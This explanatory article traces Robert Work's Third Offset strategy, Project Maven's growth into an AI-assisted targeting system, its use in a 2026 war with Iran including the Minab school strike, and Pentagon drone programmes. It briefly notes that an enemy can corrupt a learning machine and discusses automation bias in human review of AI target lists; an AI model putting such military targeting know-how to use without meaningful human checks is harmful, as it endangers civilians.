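# Robert Work's Third Offset: what he expected of AI in war and what happened

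## What Work proposed and what he expected from it

The Third Offset was a US Department of Defense effort, begun in 2014, to regain a military lead over China and Russia by building artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous machines into how American forces find and strike targets. Its chief advocate was Robert O. Work, who as Deputy Secretary of Defense from May 2014 to July 2017 was the department's second-ranking official. An offset strategy aims to counter a rival's military strengths with different technology and new ways of fighting, instead of matching its numbers. Work called his the third because he counted two earlier American offset strategies, both from the Cold War.

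*A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin et al., 2021) traces the idea through Work's career. He was a Marine Corps artillery officer for 27 years and retired as a colonel in 2001. He then joined the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank that had helped run war games against an imagined opponent modelled on a rising China. He was Under Secretary of the Navy from 2009 to 2013, then led the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also a Washington think tank, for about a year. There he and Shawn Brimley published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age* in January 2014, four months before he returned to the Pentagon. The Secretary of Defense, Chuck Hagel, announced the new effort that November.

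### The problem, and two precedents

Work (2015) explained the problem and his answer to it in full in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, a speech at CNAS on 14 December 2015. He said the United States had dominated precision warfare for 25 years, but Russia and China were now investing in "rough guided munitions parity", the ability to fire as many precision weapons as the Americans, as far and as accurately.

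Parity of this kind hurts the United States more than its rivals because of distance. American forces generally fight "away games", as Work put it in January 2015 in *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*. Most of their combat power is at home, so a rival that attacks a neighbour starts with more forces on the spot. The Americans must then break into the region under long-range missile fire and fight there against weapons as good as their own, all while under cyber and electronic attack. Work saw the fighting in eastern Ukraine as a preview. Ukrainian commanders had told the Pentagon that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes after they used their radios, and Russian jamming had brought down their drones and turned artillery shells into duds.

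How close the rivals were is less certain than the speeches suggest. In a public discussion in December 2016, transcribed in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense* (2016), Work said China and Russia had already reached rough parity. A month later he told Eliason (2017), in *An Interview with Robert O. Work*, that they had "very nearly" reached it. Gentile and colleagues, writing for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, treat the shift as a perception among defence planners and leave open how far intelligence assessments agreed.

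Both earlier offsets were meant to counter the Soviet Union's larger forces. In the early 1950s President Eisenhower's planners estimated that the West needed 92 divisions to hold off 175 Soviet ones, and he chose to rely on nuclear weapons because he would not pay for such an army. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had matched the American nuclear arsenal and the nuclear threat had lost its force, so the Pentagon turned to conventional weapons with "near-zero miss" and to the sensors that could aim them. Work took as proof of success the Soviet General Staff's conclusion, by 1984, that such weapons could serve the same purpose as tactical nuclear ones. Gentile and colleagues are more cautious, because the Warsaw Pact never invaded, so nobody knows whether either offset would have stopped it, and the Gulf War of 1991 tested the newer weapons against a far weaker army. Work therefore inferred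 a historical pattern from two cases of deterrence, neither of which was tested in battle against the Soviet Union.

### The battle network and its five additions

Work wanted to improve the battle network, which links the sensors, command systems, weapons and supply that a force uses to find and strike targets. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, a speech in Brussels in April 2016, he illustrated it with the British air defences of the Second World War. Radar and lookouts formed a sensor grid. Underground command posts, joined by telephone, formed a grid for command, control, communications and intelligence, which was used to decide where to mass the fighters. Spitfires, Hurricanes, anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons formed the effects grid. Elsewhere, he added a grid for maintenance and supply.

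The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had told Work that the competition the Pentagon needed to dominate was in AI and autonomy. Its members believed that both technologies had reached a turning point, though Work admitted that they could not prove it scientifically. He drew five "building blocks" from this advice and several internal reviews, and planned to spread them through every grid.

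Work expected learning systems to search data for signs of trouble, direct human analysts to what they should examine, and act alone where people are too slow. His example of a system acting alone was Iron Dome, the Israeli air-defence system, which calculates which incoming rockets will land on empty ground and does not fire at them.

Human–machine collaboration meant using machines to help people make better and faster decisions. Work's examples were the helmet of the F-35 fighter, which merges data from all around the aircraft into one display, and chess, where amateurs with computers had beaten grandmasters.

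Assisted human operations would connect individual soldiers to the network through wearable electronics, head-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons. Work compared them to a car's lane-departure warning. He distinguished them from "enhanced" operations, such as genetically modifying soldiers, which he expected rivals to pursue and found frightening.

In human–machine combat teaming, crewed and uncrewed systems carry out operations together. The Army was already pairing Apache helicopters with Gray Eagle drones, and the Navy was pairing P-8 patrol aircraft with Triton drones. Work expected "mother ships" that would release smaller craft, and one commander directing a swarm.

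The remaining block was a class of networked weapons able to keep working under cyber and electronic attack. During the Cold War the Pentagon had hardened its equipment against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, and Work argued that it now had to harden every system against hackers and jammers. One early example was the Small Diameter Bomb, which engineers were modifying to fly without GPS. In the December 2015 speech, Work called these weapons "semi-autonomous" when he described them and "autonomous" when he summed up a moment later. The difference matters because he also held that only people should decide to use lethal force. At Brookings he said that in defence a machine might fire by itself at incoming missiles, as the Navy's Aegis system had been able to do since 1986, but a human would make every offensive decision to kill.

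He also proposed using smart projectiles to shoot down missiles, an idea he called "raid breaker". In an April 2015 speech, transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Army War College Strategy Conference*, he complained that the United States was firing $14 million missiles at $50,000 ones. Guided rounds fired from electromagnetic railguns or ordinary artillery would reverse that cost imbalance. In January 2017 he told Eliason that the railgun had looked like the right launcher until demonstrations showed that an existing gun could fire the same projectile.

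### Seven missiles, then seven more

An example in the December 2015 speech shows how the parts were meant to work together. American forces launch seven missiles at a group of warships, called a surface action group. One missile flies high and observes how the ships defend themselves. Its sensors detect something that is not in its stored catalogue of defences, and it immediately transmits the data over the network. A learning machine analyses the data and flags a need to respond. With the machine's help, the mission commander decides how to adjust the next salvo. A command then changes the software in the missiles still waiting, so that the next seven are prepared for that defence when they launch.

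Work contrasted this approach with the slower, older routine, in which an electronic-warfare aircraft met an unknown signal, the pilot flew home and described it, engineers reproduced it, and a countermeasure followed later. Two research programmes at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), ARC and BLADE, were meant to shorten that cycle to a single mission.

The example also assumes that the observing missile can get its message out through the jamming that Work himself described in Ukraine, that a single observation is enough for the software to learn the right lesson, and that the waiting missiles will accept new instructions from their own side and reject an intruder's. Work acknowledged "a lot of skepticism" within the department about whether anyone could "perfect and protect such a network", but said that good design from the start, together with defences that learn,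 would make it possible. A year later, at Brookings, a reporter asked him how to build decision aids free of their programmers' biases and of software defects. In his answer, he also warned that an enemy who gets into a learning machine can make it learn the wrong things. He had asked the Defense Science Board to study how to counter AI as well as how to use it.

### What he expected, and by when

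Work's broadest claims concerned the military balance. In January 2015 he said the strategy would put the advantage "firmly in the hands of allied capabilities and American power projection", as Roulo reported for the Pentagon's news service in *Offset Strategy Puts Advantage in Hands of U.S., Allies* (2015). By September 2016 the wording was more modest. AI-assisted networks would "help restore the margin of operational superiority", according to *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016), a news report on a speech to the Air Force Association.

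His other expectations vary in how firmly he held them. Some are forecasts, others are exhortations in which he set a standard and assigned blame for missing it, and a few are hypotheses.

| Date and source | What Work expected | Kind | When due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2015, Roulo | Competitive advantage "firmly in the hands" of the United States and its allies | Forecast | "Over the coming decades" |
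| 8 April 2015, Department of Defense | Squads "are going to operate with robotic support", including robots against mines and snipers | Forecast | "Not-too-distant future" |
| 8 April 2015, Department of Defense | Combat in every domain will revolve around people and machines fighting together | Hypothesis, in his own word | No date |
| 14 December 2015, Work | An unmanned system is "the first thing going through the door of a breach" | Exhortation: otherwise "shame on us" | December 2025 |
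| 14 December 2015, Work | "More unmanned systems than U.S. Army and Marine Corps ground units" | Exhortation: otherwise "shame on us" | December 2025, from the context |
| 14 December 2015, Work | Infantry use "wearable electronics with uploadable combat apps" and head-up displays | Forecast: "I guarantee you" | "It won't be long" |
| 14 December 2015, Work | Learning machines give "indications and warning" of covert aggression | Forecast that he took from AI specialists | No date |
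| 14 December 2015, Work | Authoritarian states drift towards "totally automated solutions" | Hypothesis | No date |
| 21 September 2016, *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* | AI and autonomy "help restore the margin of operational superiority" | Forecast: "we believe strongly" | No date |
| 21 September 2016, *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* | "Gradual implementation of narrow AI", then a "major revolutionary step" once a learning network joins sensors to weapons | Forecast | No date |
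| January 2017, Eliason | AI in the battle network brings a "step function increase in effectiveness" | Hypothesis: it "should" | No date |
| January 2017, Eliason | Large and often unexpected shifts in the defence programme | Forecast | 2020 to 2021 |
| January 2017, Eliason | The United States never builds a completely autonomous robot that uses lethal force | Forecast: "I think the answer to that is no" | Check again in 30 years |

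Few of these have a deadline, and Work gave the best-known one almost in passing. Brimley, who was moderating, had asked how foot soldiers would cross the last hundred yards against guided weapons. Work conceded that the department had studied that question less than the problem of breaking into a region, then repeated an earlier line about a robot at the breach "ten years from now". Eight months earlier, he had told the Army War College that ground robots were "the hardest nut to crack", much harder than machines in the air, at sea or in space. His one precise target for robots was therefore on the ground, where he thought progress would be slowest. He described robotics to Eliason as "a 20- or 30-year journey".

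Work's comparison with ground units is imprecise. He did not say whether a unit was a squad, a company or a battalion, and the number of machines required would differ many times over depending on which he meant. A small quadcopter and a robotic combat vehicle would also each count as one system.

The warning machines were meant for what soldiers call the grey zone, hostile action that stays below open war. Work's example was the "little green men", the Russian troops without insignia who appeared in Crimea in 2014. In December 2015 he said AI specialists believed that spotting such an operation was only a matter of analysing large amounts of data. Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* reported that by May 2016 he was stating this view as his own. He set no test in either statement, such as how many days of warning a machine should give or how many false alarms a commander could tolerate.

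The margin of superiority is even harder to assess. Work's purpose was deterrence, and the absence of war can have many causes. Gentile and colleagues judged in 2021 that it was too early to say whether the Third Offset had offset anything.

### His own qualifications

Work attached caveats that his critics and some of his admirers tended to leave out. The most important was that the United States would not have the technology to itself. Government laboratories had produced stealth and precision weapons, but companies were driving AI, and anyone could buy what companies sell. He expected a world of "fast followers" and said he could accept this as long as America was the fast leader.

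Work cited a Bank of America Merrill Lynch study to show how quickly business was moving. According to IZA World of Labor's *Looking for a hot investment* (2015), the study forecast that robots would perform 45% of manufacturing tasks by 2025, up from 10% at the time. Work made no forecast of his own about factories, but he applied to war the bank's advice that early adopters would gain and laggards would lose. Whether the 45% forecast came true remains unsettled, because the number of robots in factories does not show what share of tasks they perform.

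Because the technology was open, Work said, "we shouldn't count on a lasting advantage". But a few minutes later he asked Congress for help "so that we can maintain a lasting advantage", and at the Army War College he had spoken of a "decisive, enduring advantage" in the same speech in which he called battlefield advantages "very short-lived". The most coherent reading is that he expected any given invention to spread quickly and hoped that the United States could keep producing the next one. In January 2017 he said outright that autonomy would not bring another 40 good years. In December 2015 he described the quality of American personnel, his favourite asset, as a marked advantage at the start of the race, but declined to promise that even this would last.

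He was equally firm that machines alone would not be an offset. He told the Air Force Association that "it drives me crazy" when people said the strategy was about AI and autonomy. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force Leading Way To 3rd Offset*, he argued in that speech that being first to field a technology "doesn't matter" unless a force can use it effectively. All the powers of the 1930s had tanks, aircraft and radios, but Germany was the first to combine them into a new way of fighting. His example of a new organisation was a joint operations centre set up to command American satellites under attack.

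This emphasis left the end state open. Work told the Brookings audience that "we don't know the destination", because there were now two great-power rivals with different strengths instead of one. He and Ashton Carter, then Secretary of Defense, had chosen to pay for demonstrations and leave the larger commitments to the next administration. Work stayed on for the first six months of that administration, and in April 2017 he set up Project Maven, a small team to apply machine learning to drone video.

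## Project Maven and the AI-assisted command network

Work signed the memo that created Project Maven on 26 April 2017, less than three months before he left office. The project dealt with one small part of the battle network. American drones were filming the campaign against the Islamic State, and the Pentagon had too few people to watch the footage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalls in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee analysts who spent sixteen-hour days searching video for tiny anomalies. *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), Trajectory Magazine's report on a speech by the project's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, described adding 1,000 analysts as neither realistic nor feasible.

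### What the team had to build

The Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017) told the team to label data, obtain or adapt algorithms, find the computing power to run them, and, in 90-day sprints, fit the results into existing military systems. The first software would detect objects in the video, classify them and alert an analyst. If that worked, the team would move on to other kinds of intelligence.

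Work complained in the memo that the department had taken only "tentative steps" with AI and needed to "move much faster". The short sprints fit that complaint, as do the monthly reports that the team had to send him personally, starting within five days. He wanted a tool that troops could use in a war they were already fighting, and if it succeeded, other offices could copy it. He had little time to see that happen himself, since he left in the month the first 90 days ended.

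Colonel Drew Cukor, the team's chief, explained the method that summer in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Government analysts and a hired labelling company first labelled objects in stored footage to train a neural network. The team began with 38 classes of object. The trained model marks possible vehicles and people in video, and an analyst checks the marks. Cukor hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

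The team met its deadline, sending its first algorithm to the Middle East in December 2017 to analyze video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. A week into the trials, the software was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

### From a detector to a command system

Stanley calls the team's original hypothesis "correct but insufficient". A commander cannot tell from a mark around a truck whose truck it is, whether a radar or an intercepted call points to the same place, or which unit could hit it. People had to piece that together themselves, in what Stanley describes as a "broken workflow" of PowerPoint slides and analysts turning between eight disconnected screens. Faster detection got findings to those analysts sooner but did not speed up the work that followed.

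The team therefore placed engineers with military units to study how the units made decisions, and the detector grew into the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir builds. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial pictures for the government, took over the imagery side of Maven in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

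*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the larger system combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other reports into a single picture of the battlefield. When an officer selects a target on the screen, the software identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike it and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was added to the system in late 2024, and commanders could then ask for lists of targets of a certain kind, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

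Maven, as Klare describes it, resembles the middle of Work's seven-missile example, where a machine flags a problem and helps a commander choose a response. Klare's account includes nothing like the last step, in which a command rewrites the software of missiles waiting to launch. Maven helps people plan strikes faster, but it does not update the weapons' software.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped put the software into use. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) presents that work as a counterexample to the usual complaints about Pentagon contracting. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a pressure group, says that in exercises 20 of the corps's soldiers matched the efficiency of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. Because this compares exercises with an actual invasion, it is better evidence that the software saved labour than that the smaller team achieved equal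 results.

A five-year contract in May 2024 extended Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, every combatant command was using it by September 2026, and it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

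### Joining the services' networks

Work's network was supposed to connect every sensor with every weapon, whichever service owned them. The Pentagon calls this goal Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2 ("combined" refers to allies). It has progressed more slowly than Maven, partly because the Army, Navy and Air Force each started its own programme. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon is requesting more than $2 billion for fiscal 2027 to move beyond "fragmented" deployments and put command software on one screen within the next year.

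Maven is now the likely centre of that effort. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg, who holds Work's old post, ordered the department to make it a program of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. A program of record is an established acquisition programme with its own place in the budget. CSET's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) summarises the order's purpose in its title. But in May Stanley told Congress only that the department would "evaluate" centralising the joint network as part of the transition, not that it had decided to do so.

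His testimony also raises a problem with the change. He says the programs of record of 2017 often delivered software that was already obsolete, and that such programmes "are not built for speed". Maven avoided this problem by starting outside them. Its promoters now want the secure funding and wide reach of an established programme while keeping the pace of a small team, and it is not yet clear whether they can have both.

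Maven is easier to adopt at headquarters than in the field. US European Command has used it to replace its older map of forces, and Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that wider Marine Corps licensing took effect on 1 October. There were fewer links to units in the field. In May, Stanley spoke of speeding delivery to one service partner and said four more tactical data nodes were due in the Middle East within days or weeks.

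### The war with Iran

The system's largest test began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls that a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Stanley's testimony credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets. Klare reports that the White House gave the same total for the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command posts and 1,500 air-defence targets.

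The pace slowed after the first day. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, put the total at more than 5,500 targets in a video. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* covered his remarks. The average was roughly 460 targets a day over the first twelve days and 290 a day over the next 26. A first strike draws on plans made in advance, so the later averages are probably a better guide to the pace the system can sustain.

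Officials have made several claims about time saved, and they measure different things.

| Source | Before | After | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley, May 2026 | Days | Seconds | "Targeting timelines", with no stated start or end |
| Stanley, May 2026 | Weeks | Hours | Synchronising targeting across Central Command's region |
| Cooper, in DefenseScoop, March 2026 | Hours, "sometimes even days" | Seconds | Unspecified "processes" that use AI tools |
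| Stanley, in Defense One, September 2026 | Hours | Minutes | Getting new satellite images to commanders, now with targets already marked |

If coordinating strikes across the region still takes hours, "seconds" cannot describe the whole process from finding a target to hitting it. Cooper was talking about sifting data, which suggests that "seconds" refers only to that step. A search that once took an analyst a day may now take seconds, and people then spend hours deciding what to do with the result. That would still be a large saving of time, and it is the kind Work had in mind when he spoke of machines helping people decide faster.

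The user figures also need care. Stanley reported "over 50 thousand users" in May and, separately, a four-fold increase in users. According to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 since the war began. If both men were counting the same thing, the four-fold rise must have started well before the war or applied to only part of the force.

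The war also showed that the Pentagon, which had built the targeting side of the software first, could choose targets faster than it could plan for replacing the weapons. Stanley conceded in September that the department had underestimated how long wars last, and that it was good at tactical uses of data but not at tying them to supply. His office is now adding munitions stocks and supply chains to Maven so that planners can prepare for a fight of 90 or 180 days. Work had included a grid for maintenance and supply in his network from the start.

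The pace of strikes did not settle the war either. According to Axios' sources in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Cooper had told the White House by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His criticism applies more to the people who set the war's aims than to Maven, which performed the task they gave it.

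### Accuracy and the school at Minab

There is little public evidence about Maven's accuracy. Besides the 80% figure from its first deployment, one comparison found that the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that the software got worse, because the images and tasks may have differed. Neither figure separates missed objects from false alarms, which have very different consequences when the next step is a missile strike. Both figures also cover only the detector, not how often the full system, which merges data and ranks targets, proposes something that nobody should strike. At the scale of the Iran campaign, even a 1% error rate would mean 130 wrong targets.

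The Pentagon's independent directorate of operational test and evaluation checks how equipment performs in realistic conditions. Defense Daily reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to justify steep cuts to the office and his decision to classify its weapons reports, which used to be public. These changes will make it harder for outsiders to check the performance of any military system, including Maven.

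The gravest known error came on the first day of the war, when American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, puts it at 175 or more and attributes the strike to a US military "targeting error".

Accounts conflict on the software's role. According to Klare, a preliminary Central Command assessment found that American intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base long after it had become a school. The assessment also found that the building had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Klare also cites officials who told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". O'Connor, writing in November, cites media reports of outdated intelligence,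 ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not released its own findings.

A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found that the school was "the intended point of impact" and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or from an attack on the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission saw "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding about the point of impact does not explain how the school came to be a target.

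On present evidence, the most likely explanation is that people failed to update a record and the targeting process, including its software, carried the mistake through to a strike. The software could still be partly at fault. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come "from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. Work had warned that an enemy might teach a learning machine the wrong things, but the error at Minab appears to have come from an old map.

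Cooper said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. The protection this gives depends on how long they have to review each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many officers work in parallel and may have examined some targets before the war, but Feldstein considers the time for review "exceedingly small". Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, fears it could turn approval into "a mere formality". Work's rule requires a person to make every offensive decision to kill, but it does not specify how well that person must be able to check the machine's suggestion.

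### The companies that supply it

Work expected commercial firms to provide the technology, but Gentile and colleagues note that from the beginning Silicon Valley was not particularly interested in selling to the military. Cukor nevertheless said in 2017 that the only way to build what the government needed was "with commercial partners alongside us".

Google was one of the first partners. Within a year of the memo, details of its role had spread among its employees and then reached the public, as SDQuebec's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018) recounts. Staff protested against doing such work for the government, and in 2018 the company declined to renew its contract. Maven survived because Palantir was willing to take over. Google later came back, and in May 2026 it joined OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others in agreeing to provide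 AI on the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026).

Anthropic was missing from that list, although Claude had been the only AI model allowed on the classified network. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions. In early March, days into the war, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had historically reserved for foreign companies. Anthropic sued. Hegseth told senators that Anthropic's chief executive, whom he did not name, should not have "sole decision-making over what we do".

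The two sides kept talking despite the lawsuit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, met senior administration officials at the White House on 17 April, and President Trump said shortly afterwards that a deal was still "possible". The Washington Examiner reported that the talks were continuing in early May, after the Pentagon had announced its agreements with the other companies.

Work was right on the central point, since private companies built Maven and the models inside it, but he said much less about the terms on which they would sell. Two Maven suppliers fell out with the Pentagon or with their own staff over the system's use, and both times the department turned to competitors. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, concluded in May that it is "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Palantir's position is hard to reconcile with that advice, since the department raised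 the ceiling of the company's Maven contract above $1 billion in 2025 and is now making the product standard across the force.

Computing power is a second limit on the commercial model. Mazol said in September that the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data, and it is asking Congress to fund government-owned centres that contractors would run. Commercial data centres have also become targets. Stanley testified that Iran aimed drones and missiles at some in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war.

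Work had warned that others could buy what companies sell, and allies have begun to do so. Adamowski (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, that Poland had signed a contract with Palantir for the Maven Smart System.

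## Robots, autonomous weapons and soldiers working with machines

Officers use Maven at a screen, but Work also wanted machines to fight alongside people. He liked to explain why with a story about chess.

### The chess tournament

Work thought a 2005 chess tournament mattered more than the computer Deep Blue's more famous defeat of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In a November 2015 speech to a defence forum, covered in Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army*, he said two amateurs with three personal computers had won the $20,000 tournament against a field of grandmasters and supercomputers. Entrants could take advice from software, but a person chose each move. Chess players call such a pairing a centaur.

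The winners' advantage had to come from how they combined player and machine, because they had neither the best player nor the best machine. Kasparov drew that lesson himself, and it suited Work because it meant that the side with better people and better habits of using software could still win, even if rivals could buy the same software. Work could also use the story to promise that a person would stay in charge. Paul Scharre, who ran a programme on future warfare at CNAS, went further than Work. In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015), he wrote that hybrid teams were the best in chess and "will be the best in combat as well".

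The part of that claim about chess was soon out of date. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs. A person who overrules a modern engine is far more likely to make the move worse than better. Centaurs did best when programs calculated well but still misjudged long-term plans in ways a person could catch.

Work made a stronger argument at the same forum than his chess example. He said automated systems rely on algorithms built from old data, while a thinking enemy keeps changing strategy. Chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, so the success of chess engines does not make a commander redundant. But it suggests that the human partner's value depends on what the machine still does badly, and that value can disappear within a few years.

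Experiments outside chess gave similar results. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combinations tended to fall short of that standard on decisions and did better when the task was to create something. Working together usually helped when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person to a stronger AI usually worsened the result, probably because people who know less than the software cannot tell when to overrule it. The experiments predate today's models, which outperform people on more tasks, so adding a person probably worsens results more often now.

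This is awkward for Work's purposes. When human analysts identified objects more accurately than Maven's software, accuracy was reason enough to have them check its output. Once the software is more accurate than the analysts, their checks may make the results less accurate, and have to be justified by accountability or by the risk that an enemy will deceive the software.

The Pentagon's favourite recent example involves writing, a task on which human-machine teams had better results in the experiments. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil, the department's in-house AI platform, to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks with nine writers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told Congress that such orders run to more than 2,000 pages and used to take six to nine months (*Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, 2026). He did not compare the quality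 of the new order with that of earlier ones, and a plan for an exercise is not tested against a real enemy.

### Would authoritarian states automate first?

In December 2015 Work suggested that authoritarian governments regard people as the weak link and will drift towards full automation. He cited the Soviet Union's plan for a completely automated battle network and a prediction by Valery Gerasimov, Russia's chief of the general staff, of a "fully roboticized unit" able to fight independently. Work thought Americans who had grown up with technology in a democracy would beat such an opponent. If the rivals responded by giving their own soldiers more initiative, he thought, their armed forces would become more meritocratic, and that might help the United States in the long run.

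The war in Ukraine offers a partial test. Greg Grant, who was Work's special assistant at the Pentagon, has spent two years visiting Ukrainian front-line units. He told Manea (2025), in *Interview with Greg Grant*, that Russia has built very good drone units, the best known of which is Rubicon. Ukrainian drone crews used to rank Russian air defences as their most valuable target and now rank Russian drone pilots first. An authoritarian army can evidently depend on skilled people. The strongest pressure to automate comes from jamming, which cuts the link between pilot and drone under any kind of government. But Russia is only one case, and China, the rival that worried Work more, has not fought a comparable war.

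Work mostly told stories about the quality of American personnel. In one, submarine crews bored on a 90-day patrol built a device that measured the electrical resistance of sweets to find the ones with peanut butter. Ukraine gives better evidence that this kind of ingenuity wins fights. Its best drone operators modify their own machines, brigades keep workshops just behind the front, and engineers often patch software against new jamming within 48 hours. But these are Ukrainians working under pressure that no American unit has faced. Scharre warned in 2015 that if people were America's main advantage, "our main disadvantage is our institutions".

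### Drones in quantity

Replicator was the Pentagon's first attempt to buy drones in bulk. Kathleen Hicks, who then held Work's old post, announced it in August 2023 and promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2024 the department had awarded contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator*). A second phase focused on defence against small drones (Albon, 2024, *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon’s Replicator buying push*). By the time the administration changed, the original effort's prospects were in doubt, according to *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025). Press reports at the August 2025 deadline put deliveries in the hundreds.

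Its successor, the Drone Dominance Program, buys simpler weapons in far larger numbers. Michael explained the change in a talk covered in Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Asymmetric Edge*. Offices across the department had been buying drones in small lots from an approved list, and a company that improved its product risked having to certify it again. Now companies compete in a series of trials called Gauntlets, with harder requirements and larger orders each time.

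The first Gauntlet drone trial, early in 2026, led to orders for about 30,000 drones. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department planned to buy about 60,000 more after the second trial and wants over 200,000 by 2027. Only 24% of the drones in the first trial flew 10 kilometres. In the second, all 11 models that attempted the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres. That is quick progress, but a drone's range doesn't indicate how often it hits its target.

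A military can buy drones without buying autonomy. In June 2026 soldiers at a National Guard training centre in Pennsylvania began learning to fly the Neros Archer so that they could teach others. The Archer is a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by watching its camera feed. It is more a cheap guided weapon than a robotic teammate. This distinction also matters in judging Work's hope that unmanned systems would outnumber Army and Marine ground units by December 2025. An order for 30,000 drones would comfortably exceed the number of companies in both services, but it came months after his date, and most of these drones destroy themselves on their first mission.

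In November the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 autonomous and counter-drone systems to Central Command in the Middle East during the year, at a cost of about $782 million. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) shows that more than 24,000 of them were for stopping drones. The rest were over 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 uncrewed boats and submarines. The attack drones have had their own squadron in the region since December 2025, and one took off from the deck of a Navy ship. The Pentagon also plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by October 2027. Work had said that technology would need new organisations of this sort.

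### Drone wingmen

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are the closest to what Work meant by human–machine combat teaming. These jet drones accompany crewed fighters and carry out strikes, reconnaissance or jamming with little direction from the pilot. Work described something similar in 2015, borrowing the idea from Paul Kaminski, a veteran of the second offset. Kaminski expected an unmanned fighter to take a long time to develop, but imagined a pilot with four drone wingmen and six knobs, each assigning them a task.

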